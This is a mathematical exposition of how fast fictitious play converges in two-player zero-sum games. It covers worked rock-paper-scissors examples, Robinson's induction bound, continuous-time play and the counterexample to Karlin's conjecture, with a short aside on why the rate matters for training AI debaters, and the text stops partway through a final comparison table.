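# How fast fictitious play and neural fictitious self-play converge

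## Zero-sum games, the fictitious play rule and what is being measured

Fictitious play is a procedure for solving two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players play the game repeatedly. In each round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as the opponent's strategy and plays the action that does best against it. The method goes back to Brown (1949), *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a RAND Corporation memorandum. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the frequencies approach a solution in every finite game of this kind. How quickly they do so has been much harder to determine, and mathematicians were still publishing new answers in 2026.

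### Payoffs, equilibrium and the duality gap

A finite zero-sum game fits into a table of numbers, the payoff matrix $A$. The row player picks a row $i$, the column player picks a column $j$ at the same moment, and the column player pays the row player the entry $a_{ij}$. A negative entry means that the money flows the other way. Rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, and with the actions in that order, has the matrix

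$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so a row player who meets paper with rock (first row, second column) loses 1.

Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to each action. If the row player uses $x$ and the column player uses $y$, the expected payment is $x^\top A y$. Entry $i$ of the vector $Ay$ is the payment the row player can expect to receive from action $i$ against $y$. A best response to $y$ is a strategy that maximises the row player's expected payment against it. Some single action always achieves that maximum, so the row player can find a best response by finding the largest entry of $Ay$. The column player makes the payment, and so looks for the smallest entry of $A^\top x$.

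Suppose the row player had to announce $x$ in advance. The column player would then hold the payment down to $\min_j (A^\top x)_j$, so a careful row player would choose $x$ to make that minimum as large as possible. Similarly, a column player who had to announce $y$ would choose it to make $\max_i (Ay)_i$ as small as possible. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that announcing first is no disadvantage when players can randomise. There is a single number $v$, called the value of the game, such that the row player has a strategy that guarantees at least $v$ against any opponent, and the column player has one that concedes at most $v$. Such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0 and the equilibrium strategy is to play each action a third of the time.

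For pairs that fall short of equilibrium, the usual measure of the shortfall is the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y) = \max_i (Ay)_i - \min_j (A^\top x)_j .$$

The actual payment $x^\top A y$ lies between the gap's two terms, so the gap is the sum of two non-negative amounts: what the row player could gain by switching to a best response, and what the column player could gain by doing the same. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The value $v$ also lies between the two terms, so they bound it even when the equilibrium is unknown. Researchers who study games with many moves call the gap exploitability and often halve it, so figures from different works may not be directly comparable.

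### Brown's rule

Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ now be count vectors: entry $i$ of $x_t$ is the number of times the row player has used action $i$ in the first $t$ rounds, and $y_t$ does the same for the column player. Both start at zero. In the simultaneous form of fictitious play the players choose

$$i_t \in \arg\max_i (Ay_t)_i, \qquad j_t \in \arg\min_j (A^\top x_t)_j$$

and each adds one to the count of the action just used. The number $(Ay_t)_i$ is a cumulative score. As Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, explain it, this is the total that row action $i$ would have earned against everything the column player has done so far. Dividing all the scores by $t$ leaves their order alone, so a best response to the counts is also a best response to the average strategy $y_t/t$. When several actions share the best score, a tie-breaking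 rule picks one of them. In the first round every score is zero and the choice is arbitrary.

In the alternating form, the players take turns, and the column player responds to counts that already include the row player's latest action. If the row player opens with rock, the column player opens with paper, whereas in the simultaneous form both might well open with rock. Brown's original version was the alternating one. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005) traces how it dropped out of the literature after Lloyd Shapley chose the simultaneous form "for simplicity" in 1964 and later writers followed him. Robinson's proof covers both forms, and she remarked that the alternating one seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. The calculation below uses the simultaneous form.

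### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

The rock-paper-scissors matrix is skew-symmetric ($A = -A^\top$), so the two players face identical problems. If both start from zero and break ties the same way, they choose the same action in every round, and one count vector describes them both. The gap then simplifies to twice the largest cumulative score divided by $t$.

Ties go to whichever action comes first in the order rock, paper, scissors. Each play of rock adds the first column of $A$ to the scores, which leaves rock's score unchanged, raises paper's by one and lowers scissors' by one. Each play of paper adds the second column, and each play of scissors adds the third. The first nine rounds are as follows.

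| Round | Both play | Scores afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | (0, 1, −1) |
| 2 | paper | (−1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | paper | (−2, 1, 1) |
| 4 | paper | (−3, 1, 2) |
| 5 | scissors | (−2, 0, 2) |
| 6 | scissors | (−1, −1, 2) |
| 7 | scissors | (0, −2, 2) |
| 8 | scissors | (1, −3, 2) |
| 9 | scissors | (2, −4, 2) |

After nine rounds the counts are (1, 3, 5), so the average strategy plays rock 1/9 of the time, paper 3/9 and scissors 5/9. Against that mixture, rock earns 5/9 − 3/9 = 2/9, the highest payoff available. Each player could gain 2/9 by switching to rock, so the gap is 4/9.

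The pattern continues in runs, and *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives it in closed form. After $9k^2$ rounds the scores are $(2k, -4k, 2k)$; the table ends at $k = 1$. Rock and scissors are tied, and the tie goes to rock. During the run of rock that follows, paper gains one point per round. It takes $6k$ rounds to climb from $-4k$ to $2k$ and one more to get past the tie, so the run lasts $6k+1$ rounds and leaves the scores at $(2k, 2k+1, -4k-1)$. Scissors then climbs while both players stay on paper for $6k+3$ rounds. Finally, rock climbs back during $6k+5$ rounds of scissors, and the scores end at $(2k+2, -4k-4, 2k+2)$. This is the starting pattern with $k+1$ in place of $k$, so the cycle repeats forever with longer runs each time.

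The rate can be read off directly. At $t = 9k^2$ the largest score is $2k$, so

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \frac{2 \cdot 2k}{9k^2} = \frac{4}{9k} = \frac{4}{3\sqrt{t}} .$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives the 4/9 in the table. The square root arises because the top score rises by only 2 in each cycle of three runs, while the cycles keep getting longer.

To bring the gap down to 0.01, $\sqrt{t}$ must reach about 133, and $t$ about 17,800. (The true curve is slightly jagged. The gap first touches 0.01 at round 17,600, rises above it twice, and stays at or below it from round 18,000.) A gap of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many rounds, close to 1.8 million, even though the game has only three actions and its solution is easy to guess.

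All of this concerns the average strategy, which is lost if a run of fictitious play keeps only the final action. The latest action never gets any better. In round 9 both players choose scissors, and each could gain a full point by switching to rock, so the gap of that pair of actions is 2. The gap is also 2 in every other round, including round 17,800. Berger points out that if the actions ever settle down, they can only settle on an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and rock-paper-scissors has none.

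The average also need not converge to a single strategy when a game has many equilibria. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives an example in which the row player has two actions, with payoffs (1, 0, ¼) and (0, 1, ¼) against the column player's three. The column player can limit the row player's payoff to ¼ by playing the third action, so every mixture that puts between ¼ and ¾ of its weight on the first row is optimal. Moon proved that when a player's equilibrium set has some breadth, as it does here, and every strategy in it uses all of the player's actions, the average of a player who starts with no prior beliefs does not converge to a point under any tie-breaking rule. The average still approaches the set and the gap still goes to zero, which is a good reason to track the gap rather than the strategy's position.

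### Regret

Much of the modern literature states its results in terms of regret. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is the difference between what the best single fixed action would have earned over those rounds and what the player did earn. Write $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the two average strategies and $P$ for the total the row player has actually received. The row player's best fixed action would have earned $T \max_i (A\bar{y})_i$, and the column player's would have held the payments to $T \min_j (A^\top \bar{x})_j$. The regrets are therefore

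$$R_1 = T\max_i (A\bar{y})_i - P, \qquad R_2 = P - T\min_j (A^\top \bar{x})_j .$$

When the two are added, $P$ cancels. Dividing by $T$ leaves

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T} = \mathrm{Gap}(\bar{x}, \bar{y}),$$

so the two players' average regrets sum to the duality gap. In the nine rounds above both players always chose the same action, so no money changed hands, while always playing rock would have earned 2. Each has a regret of 2, each average regret is 2/9, and the sum is 4/9 again.

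The identity lets results carry over between game solving and online learning, the study of how to choose well in repeated rounds against an unknown sequence of payoffs. In online learning the fictitious play rule is called follow-the-leader, and it has a poor reputation. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that its regret can grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case. For example, an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who knows the rule and how it breaks ties can predict the follower's next action and beat it every time, so the follower loses $T$ points in $T$ rounds. The totals that the three fixed actions would have scored add up to zero, so the best of them would have scored at least zero, and the follower's average regret never falls below 1. Robinson's theorem holds because both players follow the rule, so it doesn't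 protect a player who follows it alone.

### Iterations and samples

Each round of the hand calculation only required looking up a column of the matrix and adding it to the scores, which is possible because the matrix is known. Lazarsfeld and colleagues likewise assume that each player sees the whole payoff vector after every round, including what the unused actions would have earned. But there are better methods for a matrix that someone can write down. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) point out in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that linear programming computes the equilibrium in polynomial time.

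Fictitious play is more interesting when the matrix is far too large to write down and one can only find a good reply to a given opponent. Wang places it among the algorithms that access a game only through a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes an opponent's strategy and returns a best response to it. The oracle may be exact, or it may be a learning algorithm that improves by trial and error over many games against the opponent. With a learned oracle, the iteration count is the number of best-response-and-average rounds needed to reach a given gap, while the sample complexity is the number of games needed, including those spent learning each response. If learning one response took 1,000 games (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), 17,800 iterations would take about 17.8 million games for each player. The convergence theorems bound the iteration count and assume that every response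 is exactly best, but learned responses seldom are.

### Why someone training debaters would care

The debate game is one of these very large games. Two AI models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to defend their own answer or argue against the other's. A judge, human in the original proposal, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and a win for one model is a loss for the other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way of getting truthful answers from capable systems, with the debaters learning by playing against copies of themselves (self-play). *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) formalises it as a zero-sum extensive-form game (a tree of successive moves) and treats the judge as part of the set-up rather than as a third player.

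Irving and his co-authors conjecture that in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Even if that is right, it doesn't cover debaters whose training stopped well short of equilibrium. The gap measures this shortfall. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a gap of 0.01 means that the two debaters could between them add half a percentage point to their chances of winning by switching to best responses, and a gap of 0.5 means 25 points. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the argument a developer might make that a debate-trained system is safe. That argument needs training to end near a global equilibrium of the game, and the paper warns that debate may come with "bad constants or exponents". In the formula for rock-paper-scissors, the constant is 4/3 and the exponent of $t$ is 1/2. If the exponent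 were 1/3 and the constant stayed the same, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take about 2.4 million rounds instead of 17,800.

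## Robinson's proof and the rate it gives

Robinson's paper proves that the duality gap goes to zero but states no rate of convergence. The proof does imply a bound on the number of rounds needed, and for more than sixty years that bound was the best general guarantee available. The argument is by induction on the size of the payoff matrix. It shows that fictitious play converges on a matrix if it converges on every smaller one.

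### The induction

The proof follows the cumulative scores instead of the averages. Robinson writes $V(t)$ for the row player's scores $Ay_t$ and $U(t)$ for the column player's scores $A^\top x_t$. Each round adds a column of $A$ to $V$ and a row of $A$ to $U$. The quantity to control is

$$G(t) = \max V(t) - \min U(t),$$

which is $t$ times the duality gap of the average strategies. Call it the total gap. The gap goes to zero if the total gap grows more slowly than $t$.

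Robinson allows the scores to start at any vectors with $\min U(0) = \max V(0)$, so the players may bring scores left over from earlier play as long as the total gap starts at zero. She calls such a run a vector system. She needs this freedom because the induction cuts a run in the middle and treats the rest as a new run of a smaller game. The argument works for any way of breaking ties.

In a stretch of $t$ rounds, a row is eligible if it has the highest score in $V$ at some moment, ties included. A column is eligible if it has the lowest score in $U$ at some moment. The proof considers two cases, one where every row and column is eligible and one where at least one is not.

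Suppose first that all of them are. Let $a$ be the largest payoff in absolute value, so that no score moves by more than $a$ in a round. Every column had the lowest score at some point in the stretch. Since then its score has risen by at most $at$ and the minimum has fallen by at most $at$, so at the end all the column scores lie within $2at$ of one another. The same goes for the row scores. The two sets of scores can't lie far apart either, because the lowest row score never exceeds the highest column score. (With zero starting scores, both sit on either side of $t$ times the payment between the two average strategies.) Putting these facts together gives

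$$G \le 4at$$

at the end of the stretch, however large the total gap was at the beginning.

This bound is loose. In the nine rounds of rock-paper-scissors worked out above, each of the three actions leads at some point and $a = 1$, so the bound is 36, while the actual total gap after round 9 is 4.

If instead some row is never in the lead, the row player never uses it, and play goes as if the row were deleted from the matrix. The stretch is therefore a run of fictitious play on a smaller matrix, starting with scores left over from earlier rounds. Those scores may not meet the starting condition, but adding the same constant to every column score fixes this without changing which column is lowest. By the induction hypothesis, the total gap on a smaller matrix grows slowly, so we can choose a block length $t^*$ long enough that on every smaller matrix the total gap after $t^*$ rounds is below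 $\tfrac12 \varepsilon t^*$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap we are aiming for. A block in which some row or column is never in the lead then adds less than $\tfrac12 \varepsilon t^*$ to the total gap of the full game.

To finish, divide the first $t$ rounds into blocks of length $t^*$ and look for the last one in which every row and column was eligible. At its end the total gap was at most $4at^*$. Each later block had an idle row or column and added less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$, so

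$$G(t) < 4at^* + \tfrac12 \varepsilon t .$$

The right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon t$ once $t \ge 8at^*/\varepsilon$. The same bound holds if no block had every row and column eligible. The induction starts from the one-by-one matrix, where neither player has a choice and the total gap stays at zero.

### Counting the rounds

The last step says how much each row or column costs. To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ on a matrix, take the number of rounds that would reach $\varepsilon/2$ on any matrix with one row or column fewer, and multiply it by $8a/\varepsilon$. Getting from an $m \times n$ matrix down to a single entry takes $m+n-2$ deletions, and the target halves each time. The number of rounds is therefore, apart from rounding,

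$$\frac{8a}{\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{16a}{\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{32a}{\varepsilon} \cdots \qquad (m+n-2 \text{ factors}).$$

Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mathrm{Gap} \le 8a \cdot 2^{(m+n-3)/2} \; t^{-1/(m+n-2)} .$$

Shapiro published a bound with this exponent in *Note on a computation method in the theory of games* (1958). Theorists usually write it as $O(t^{-1/(m+n-2)})$, where the $O$ omits a constant factor that depends on the matrix but not on $t$. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*, give this factor as $a \cdot 2^{m+n}$, which is somewhat larger than the one above. Adding actions therefore weakens the bound by moving the exponent closer to zero and increasing the constant.

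The table shows how many rounds the bound requires for a gap of 0.1 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The middle column ignores the constant, and the last column uses the product above.

| Game | Rounds, ignoring the constant | Rounds, with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | $10^2$ | 12,800 |
| 3 by 3 | $10^4$ | $2.6 \times 10^9$ |
| 5 by 5 | $10^8$ | $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 10 by 10 | $10^{18}$ | $2 \times 10^{80}$ |

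Even the $10^{18}$ rounds for a ten-by-ten game would take about 32 years at a billion rounds per second, while linear programming solves a game of that size almost instantly.

This upper bound doesn't show that any game is that slow. Rock-paper-scissors reaches a gap of 0.1 after about 180 rounds, while the bound allows 2.6 billion. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is $t^{-1/2}$ for all games, but the bound gives that rate only for two-by-two games. Examining when the total gap grows helps determine how slow a particular game is.

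### The total gap grows only when a best response switches

In one round of simultaneous play, the row player uses row $i$, which has the highest score, and the column player uses column $j$, which has the lowest. The total gap before the round is the difference between these two scores. The round adds $a_{ij}$ to both scores, so their difference doesn't change. If $i$ and $j$ are still best responses after the round, the total gap is therefore the same as before.

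If some other row $i'$ now has the highest score, or some other column $j'$ the lowest, the total gap has grown by the amounts by which the new leaders are ahead of the old ones:

$$G(t+1) - G(t) = \big[V_{i'}(t+1) - V_i(t+1)\big] + \big[U_j(t+1) - U_{j'}(t+1)\big].$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so the total gap never falls. There is also a limit on how much it can rise. Row $i'$ was not ahead of row $i$ before the round, so its lead can't exceed what it gained on $i$ during the round, which is $a_{i'j} - a_{ij}$. For the columns the limit is $a_{ij} - a_{ij'}$. Adding the two cancels $a_{ij}$ and leaves

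$$0 \le G(t+1) - G(t) \le a_{i'j} - a_{ij'} \le R,$$

where $R$ is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of the matrix.

Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, prove the same fact for diagonal matrices whose non-zero entries are positive. A lemma by Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, covers the quiet rounds for any matrix. If each player's average moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a best response, and both responses remain best, the gap is multiplied by $1-\eta$. In fictitious play $\eta = 1/(t+1)$, so the factor is $t/(t+1)$ and $t$ times the gap stays constant.

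Dividing by $t$ shows that the gap is never larger than $R$ times the share of rounds after which a best response switched. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a gap of 0.1 means that the players have switched in at least one round out of twenty. For the gap to shrink only like $t^{-1/3}$, they must switch in roughly $t^{2/3}$ of the first $t$ rounds. A ten-by-ten game as slow as Robinson's bound permits would need about $t^{17/18}$ switches, so the players would have to switch almost constantly, with each switch adding nearly the maximum possible amount to $t$ times the gap.

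In the first $9k^2$ rounds of rock-paper-scissors there are only $3k$ switches, counting the one that follows the final tie. The moves from rock to paper and from paper to scissors each add 2 to the total gap, which is the most the payoffs allow. Both increases occur because the tie-breaking rule keeps the old action one round too long. The move from scissors back to rock adds nothing, because it happens exactly at a tie and the rule breaks ties in favor of rock. The $2k$ increases of 2 give a total gap of $4k$, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

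So a proof of fast convergence has to show that the switches become rare, or that most of them add little to the total gap. Abernethy and colleagues sketch how the square root can arise in the diagonal games, with ties broken in a fixed order. In these games, two successive runs of unchanged play together last at least about as many rounds as the total gap at their start. Suppose each such pair of runs adds $c$ to the total gap. After $s$ pairs the total gap is $cs$, but the pairs have taken at least about $c(1 + 2 + \dots + s) \approx cs^2/2$ rounds. After $t$ rounds, the total gap is therefore at most about $\sqrt{2ct}$, and the gap at most about $\sqrt{2c/t}$. The larger the total gap becomes, the longer a challenger takes to catch up with the leader, and this delays the next increase, but not every matrix has this property.

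The cancellation of $a_{ij}$ also requires a zero-sum game, because only then do both players' scores come from the same matrix. In other games, the averages can fail to converge. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) contains three-action variants of rock-paper-scissors in which they cycle forever.

### Continuous time

The total gap increases because the players overshoot. The new best response takes the lead partway through a round, but the players can't switch to it until the round is over. If they could switch at once, every switch would happen exactly at a tie and the total gap would stay constant, so the gap would fall like $1/t$.

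Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*, proved that this is the rate when play runs in continuous time. Hofbauer and Sorin, in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, have a short derivation. In ordinary fictitious play, round $t+1$ moves each average strategy a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way towards a best response. Let the steps become infinitely small and measure time by $s = \ln t$. The averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ then follow

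$$\frac{d\bar x}{ds} = \alpha - \bar x, \qquad \frac{d\bar y}{ds} = \beta - \bar y,$$

where $\alpha$ is a best response to $\bar y$ and $\beta$ is a best response to $\bar x$. The gap is $\alpha^\top A \bar y - \bar x^\top A \beta$. The best responses change over time, but at almost every moment one can differentiate the gap as if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were fixed. (Economists know this as the envelope theorem: a small change in the best action has no first-order effect on the best payoff.) The result is

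$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Gap}}{ds} = \alpha^\top A(\beta - \bar y) - (\alpha - \bar x)^\top A \beta = -\mathrm{Gap} .$$

The payoff $\alpha^\top A\beta$ cancels, just as $a_{ij}$ did above. The gap therefore falls like $e^{-s}$, which is $1/t$ in the original time, and the exponent does not depend on the number of actions.

Hofbauer and Sorin also prove that the gap falls at least as fast when the payoff is concave in one player's strategy and convex in the other's. Since the gap can only reach zero if the game has a value, their argument also proves the minimax theorem for these games. Brown had already argued informally that the continuous process converges, and *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games* gives a simpler proof than Harris's.

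Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. If the continuous process starts where the first round of the table ends, with scores (0, 1, −1), both players move to paper and stay there until scissors catches up, at (−2, 1, 1). They switch to scissors at that instant, and every run from then on lasts exactly three units of time. The top score stays at 1, so the total gap stays at 2 and the gap reaches 0.01 at $t = 200$. Ordinary play with the table's tie-breaking rule needs about 17,800 rounds to reach the same gap.

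Because the payoffs here are whole numbers, ordinary play can follow this path exactly, and so also have a gap of $2/t$, if it breaks every tie in favour of the action that has just caught up. But in a matrix with less regular payoffs, the new leader will usually draw ahead in the middle of a round, so there is no tie and a tie-breaking rule cannot keep play on the path.

According to Markakis and Santorinaios, Harris claimed that discrete play would also have the $1/t$ rate, but going from continuous to discrete time proved harder than that and slowed the process down. The effect of discrete steps persists because the scores, unlike the averages, don't move in smaller and smaller steps. An overshoot in round one million can add as much to the total gap as one in round ten. How much the process slows depends on how often the overshoots happen.

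Hofbauer and Sorin derive convergence of the discrete procedure from convergence of the continuous one. Over any fixed length of time $s$, discrete play stays close to some continuous path once its steps are small enough, and if $s is long enough, every continuous path is near the set of equilibria by the end of it. This proves Robinson's theorem without the induction over smaller matrices. It gives no rate, because the proof doesn't bound the number of rounds needed before the steps are small enough.

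### Where the averages go

Robinson's theorem is about payoffs, and a vanishing payoff gap doesn't guarantee that a player's average strategy converges. The average does converge if the player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is almost always the case when payoffs are drawn at random. When payoffs come from a short list such as win, lose and draw, the player may have several equilibrium strategies, and the average can keep moving among them.

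Moon's example with row payoffs (1, 0, ¼) and (0, 1, ¼) shows why. Suppose the row player's weight on the first row is strictly between ¼ and ¾, the optimal range, and the second row has the higher score. The column player's only best response is the third column, which pays both rows the same, so the second row keeps its lead and the row player keeps playing it. The first row's weight drifts down, and the column player switches to the first column, which pays only the first row, only once that weight is below ¼. After a few such rounds the first row takes the lead, and the drift reverses.

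To bring the weight on the first row from ¾ down to ¼, the row player has to use the second row until the total number of rounds has tripled. Each swing therefore takes about three times as long as the one before but is no narrower. Moon calls this inertia. It rules out settling at an interior point of the equilibrium set, and a separate counting argument rules out settling at the edge. At the edge, the column player must keep departing from the third column, and those departures favour one row over the other, so the row player can't keep using both rows as a fixed mixture would require.

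When actions are exact duplicates, the tie-breaking rule alone can keep the average strategy from converging. Moon considers a player with two actions whose payoff is always zero. If the player chooses between them uniformly at random, the average converges to one half on each, but under a certain deterministic rule the weight on the second action keeps returning to both 1/2 and 2/3. The gap is zero throughout, so this doesn't lower the player's payoff.

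Brandt and colleagues found a more surprising separation between the gap and the strategies, in a game with a single equilibrium. The players share three actions, and the row player's payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -\varepsilon \\ 1 & 0 & -\varepsilon \\ \varepsilon & \varepsilon & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \varepsilon = 2^{-k}.$$

The third action beats each of the others by only $\varepsilon$, and both players always use it in equilibrium. If both players start fictitious play with the first action, the scores after one round are $(0, 1, \varepsilon)$, and both move to the second action. From then on the second action's score stays at 1 while the third action's score grows by $\varepsilon$ per round, so the third action needs $2^k$ rounds to draw level. With $k = 20$, neither player uses the equilibrium action in the first 1,048,576 rounds, even though writing down the matrix takes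 only about $k$ bits.

The delay can be long even without a small $\varepsilon$. Brandt and colleagues also build games with $2k+1$ actions and payoffs of only −1, 0 and 1, in which fictitious play can run for $2^k$ rounds without using any equilibrium action. This requires unfavourable tie-breaking as well as an unfavourable start. With $k = 4$, the game has nine actions, and the players may use none of the four equilibrium actions in the first 16 rounds. Brandt and colleagues take such examples as a reason to doubt that fictitious play explains how people reach equilibrium.

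In the three-action game, the gap shrinks even while the averages put no weight on the equilibrium action. The top score is 1 throughout the wait, so the total gap is 2 and the gap is $2/t$, the same as in continuous time. After 1,000 rounds it is 0.002. Because the gap shrinks this fast, the result doesn't contradict Karlin's conjecture, as Daskalakis and Pan point out. A player who always uses the second action loses only $\varepsilon$ per round to an opponent who uses the third. That is good enough for someone who wants strategies that are hard to exploit, but someone who wants to know which actions the equilibrium uses could wait a million rounds and still get the wrong answer.

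## Karlin's conjecture and the role of ties

In his 1959 book *Mathematical Methods and Theory in Games, Programming, and Economics*, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the duality gap of fictitious play is $O(t^{-1/2})$ in every finite zero-sum game, where only the constant may depend on the payoff matrix. Equivalently, the two players' regrets after $T$ rounds would add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$.

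There were good reasons to believe Karlin's conjecture. Robinson's bound gives the conjectured rate for two-by-two games, and many related procedures reach it in games of any size. One is follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. The continuous-time process converges faster, at $1/t$, so play in discrete rounds could be somewhat slower and still meet the conjectured rate. Simulations also supported the conjecture. Daskalakis and Pan tried games with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and saw the gap fall at about the conjectured rate. Abernethy and colleagues, in their work on diagonal matrices, ran fictitious play on 100 random ten-by-ten games, and even the largest total gap among the 100 runs grew no faster than $\sqrt{t}$.

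Karlin's conjecture lets a player choose any action when several are equally good, and the choice may change from one tie to the next. Daskalakis and Pan call this the strong form of the conjecture, in which the rate must hold however the players break ties, even if an adversary picks the tie-breaks to slow convergence. The weak form requires the rate to hold only when players break ties by a fixed priority order or at random.

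Ties matter because the total gap grows only when a player overshoots, and at an exact tie a player can often choose between switching now, without increasing the gap, and switching one round late.

### Two boxes

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form in 2014 with a game whose payoff matrix is the $n \times n$ identity matrix. The row player receives 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise, as if the column player hid in one of $n$ boxes and the row player opened one. In equilibrium both choose uniformly at random, so the row player finds the column player with probability $1/n$.

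In this game, the seeker's score for a box is the number of times the hider has used it, and the hider's score for a box is the number of times the seeker has opened it. Under fictitious play, the seeker therefore opens the box that the hider has used most, and the hider uses the box that the seeker has opened least. The total gap is the number of times the hider has used its most-used box minus the number of times the seeker has opened its least-opened box.

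The difference between two of a player's scores changes by at most 1 per round, so a box must tie for the lead before it can take the lead. After the first round, the total gap therefore grows only because of how the players break ties.

With two boxes, Daskalakis and Pan break every tie to make the total gap as large as possible. This means each player who reaches a tie stays on the old box for one more round. The table shows the key rounds among the first 30.

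| After round | Seeker's counts | Hider's counts | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | 2 |
| 6 | (1, 5) | (3, 3) | 2 |
| 7 | (1, 6) | (4, 3) | 3 |
| 12 | (6, 6) | (9, 3) | 3 |
| 13 | (7, 6) | (10, 3) | 4 |
| 20 | (14, 6) | (10, 10) | 4 |
| 21 | (15, 6) | (10, 11) | 5 |
| 30 | (15, 15) | (10, 20) | 5 |

After round 2 the seeker has opened both boxes once, so the hider is indifferent. The hider keeps using box 2, and the total gap rises from 1 to 2. After round 6 the seeker is indifferent and stays on box 2, which raises the total gap to 3. The pattern repeats with longer and longer runs. After $2k(2k-1)$ rounds the seeker has opened both boxes equally often and the total gap is $2k-1$, so the duality gap is exactly $1/(2k)$. It reaches 0.1 at round 90 and 0.01 at round 9,900.

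This is a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, which agrees with the conjecture.

### Three boxes

The counterexample starts with three boxes. Daskalakis and Pan have the players repeatedly replay the two-box run inside the larger game, each time from level scores. In the two-box game itself, the growing total gap makes the runs longer and the switches rarer. Restarting from level scores brings back the short early runs, where overshoots come quickly, without reducing the total gap.

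One of these restarts happens between rounds 12 and 30. After round 12 the seeker has opened each box four times and, with the boxes suitably numbered, the hider's counts are (2, 4, 6). The total gap is 6 − 4 = 2.

For the next six rounds the seeker keeps opening box 3, the hider's most-used box. Boxes 1 and 2 tie for least opened, so the hider may split the six rounds between them in any way, and uses box 1 four times and box 2 twice. The hider's counts are now (6, 6, 6) and the seeker's are (4, 4, 10). The total gap is still 2.

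The hider now avoids box 3 because the seeker has opened it so often, and the seeker can ignore it because the hider's count there is never higher than the highest of the other two. On boxes 1 and 2 each player has level scores, as at the start of a two-box game, so the players can copy the first 12 rounds of the table above. These add (6, 6) to the seeker's counts and (9, 3) to the hider's. After round 30 the seeker's counts are (10, 10, 10) and the hider's are (15, 9, 6), so the total gap has risen to 5. The increase of 3 is the total gap of the two-box game after 12 rounds. Since the seeker's counts are level again, the players can repeat the procedure.

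The copied run must end when it has added six to each of the other boxes, because the seeker opened box 3 six times during the levelling. The two-box run is level at six openings each, and also at 1, 15 and 28, but not at the numbers in between. Two restarts later the levelling takes 30 rounds, and the run has no level point at 30. Daskalakis and Pan make up the difference with padding rounds, in which the players break ties more favourably and the total gap of the copied game stays at 1 while the counts rise. For a target of 30, the padding brings the counts to (3, 3) for the seeker and (2, 4) for the hider, which are the counts after round 2 of the table with 2 added to each. Adding the same number to every count doesn't change which box is ahead, so the players can continue from round 3 of the table and finish at (30, 30).

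The rate follows from counting. Suppose the total gap is $G$ when a restart begins. The levelling takes $3G$ rounds and the copied run takes $6G$, and the copied run adds about $\sqrt{6G}$ to the total gap. So

$$\frac{dG}{dt} \approx \frac{\sqrt{6G}}{9G}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad G \approx 0.55\, t^{2/3}.$$

The duality gap is then about $0.55\, t^{-1/3}$. It reaches 0.01 after about 167,000 rounds, compared with 9,900 for two boxes.

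### More boxes, and what "exponentially slow" means

The same step leads from three boxes to four, and from any number to the next. With $n$ boxes, the seeker stays on one box for $nG$ rounds while the hider levels the counts, and then both players copy a slow run of the game with $n-1$ boxes. By the induction hypothesis, the copied run adds an amount of order $G^{(n-2)/(n-1)}$. After $i$ restarts the total gap is of order $i^{\,n-1}$ and the number of rounds is of order $i^{\,n}$, so the duality gap is of order $i^{-1}$, or

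$$\mathrm{Gap} = \Theta(t^{-1/n}),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the gap stays between two constant multiples of $t^{-1/n}$. The constants depend on $n$. Daskalakis and Pan remark that the construction gives this rate at all times and not only at the restarts, and that the result also holds when the players move alternately.

They describe the convergence as exponentially slow. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ rounds, which is exponential in the number of actions $n$ but polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for a fixed game. The table compares this with Karlin's rate and Robinson's bound at a gap of 0.1, ignoring all constants.

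| Actions per player | Karlin's rate | Identity matrix, worst tie-breaks | Robinson's bound |
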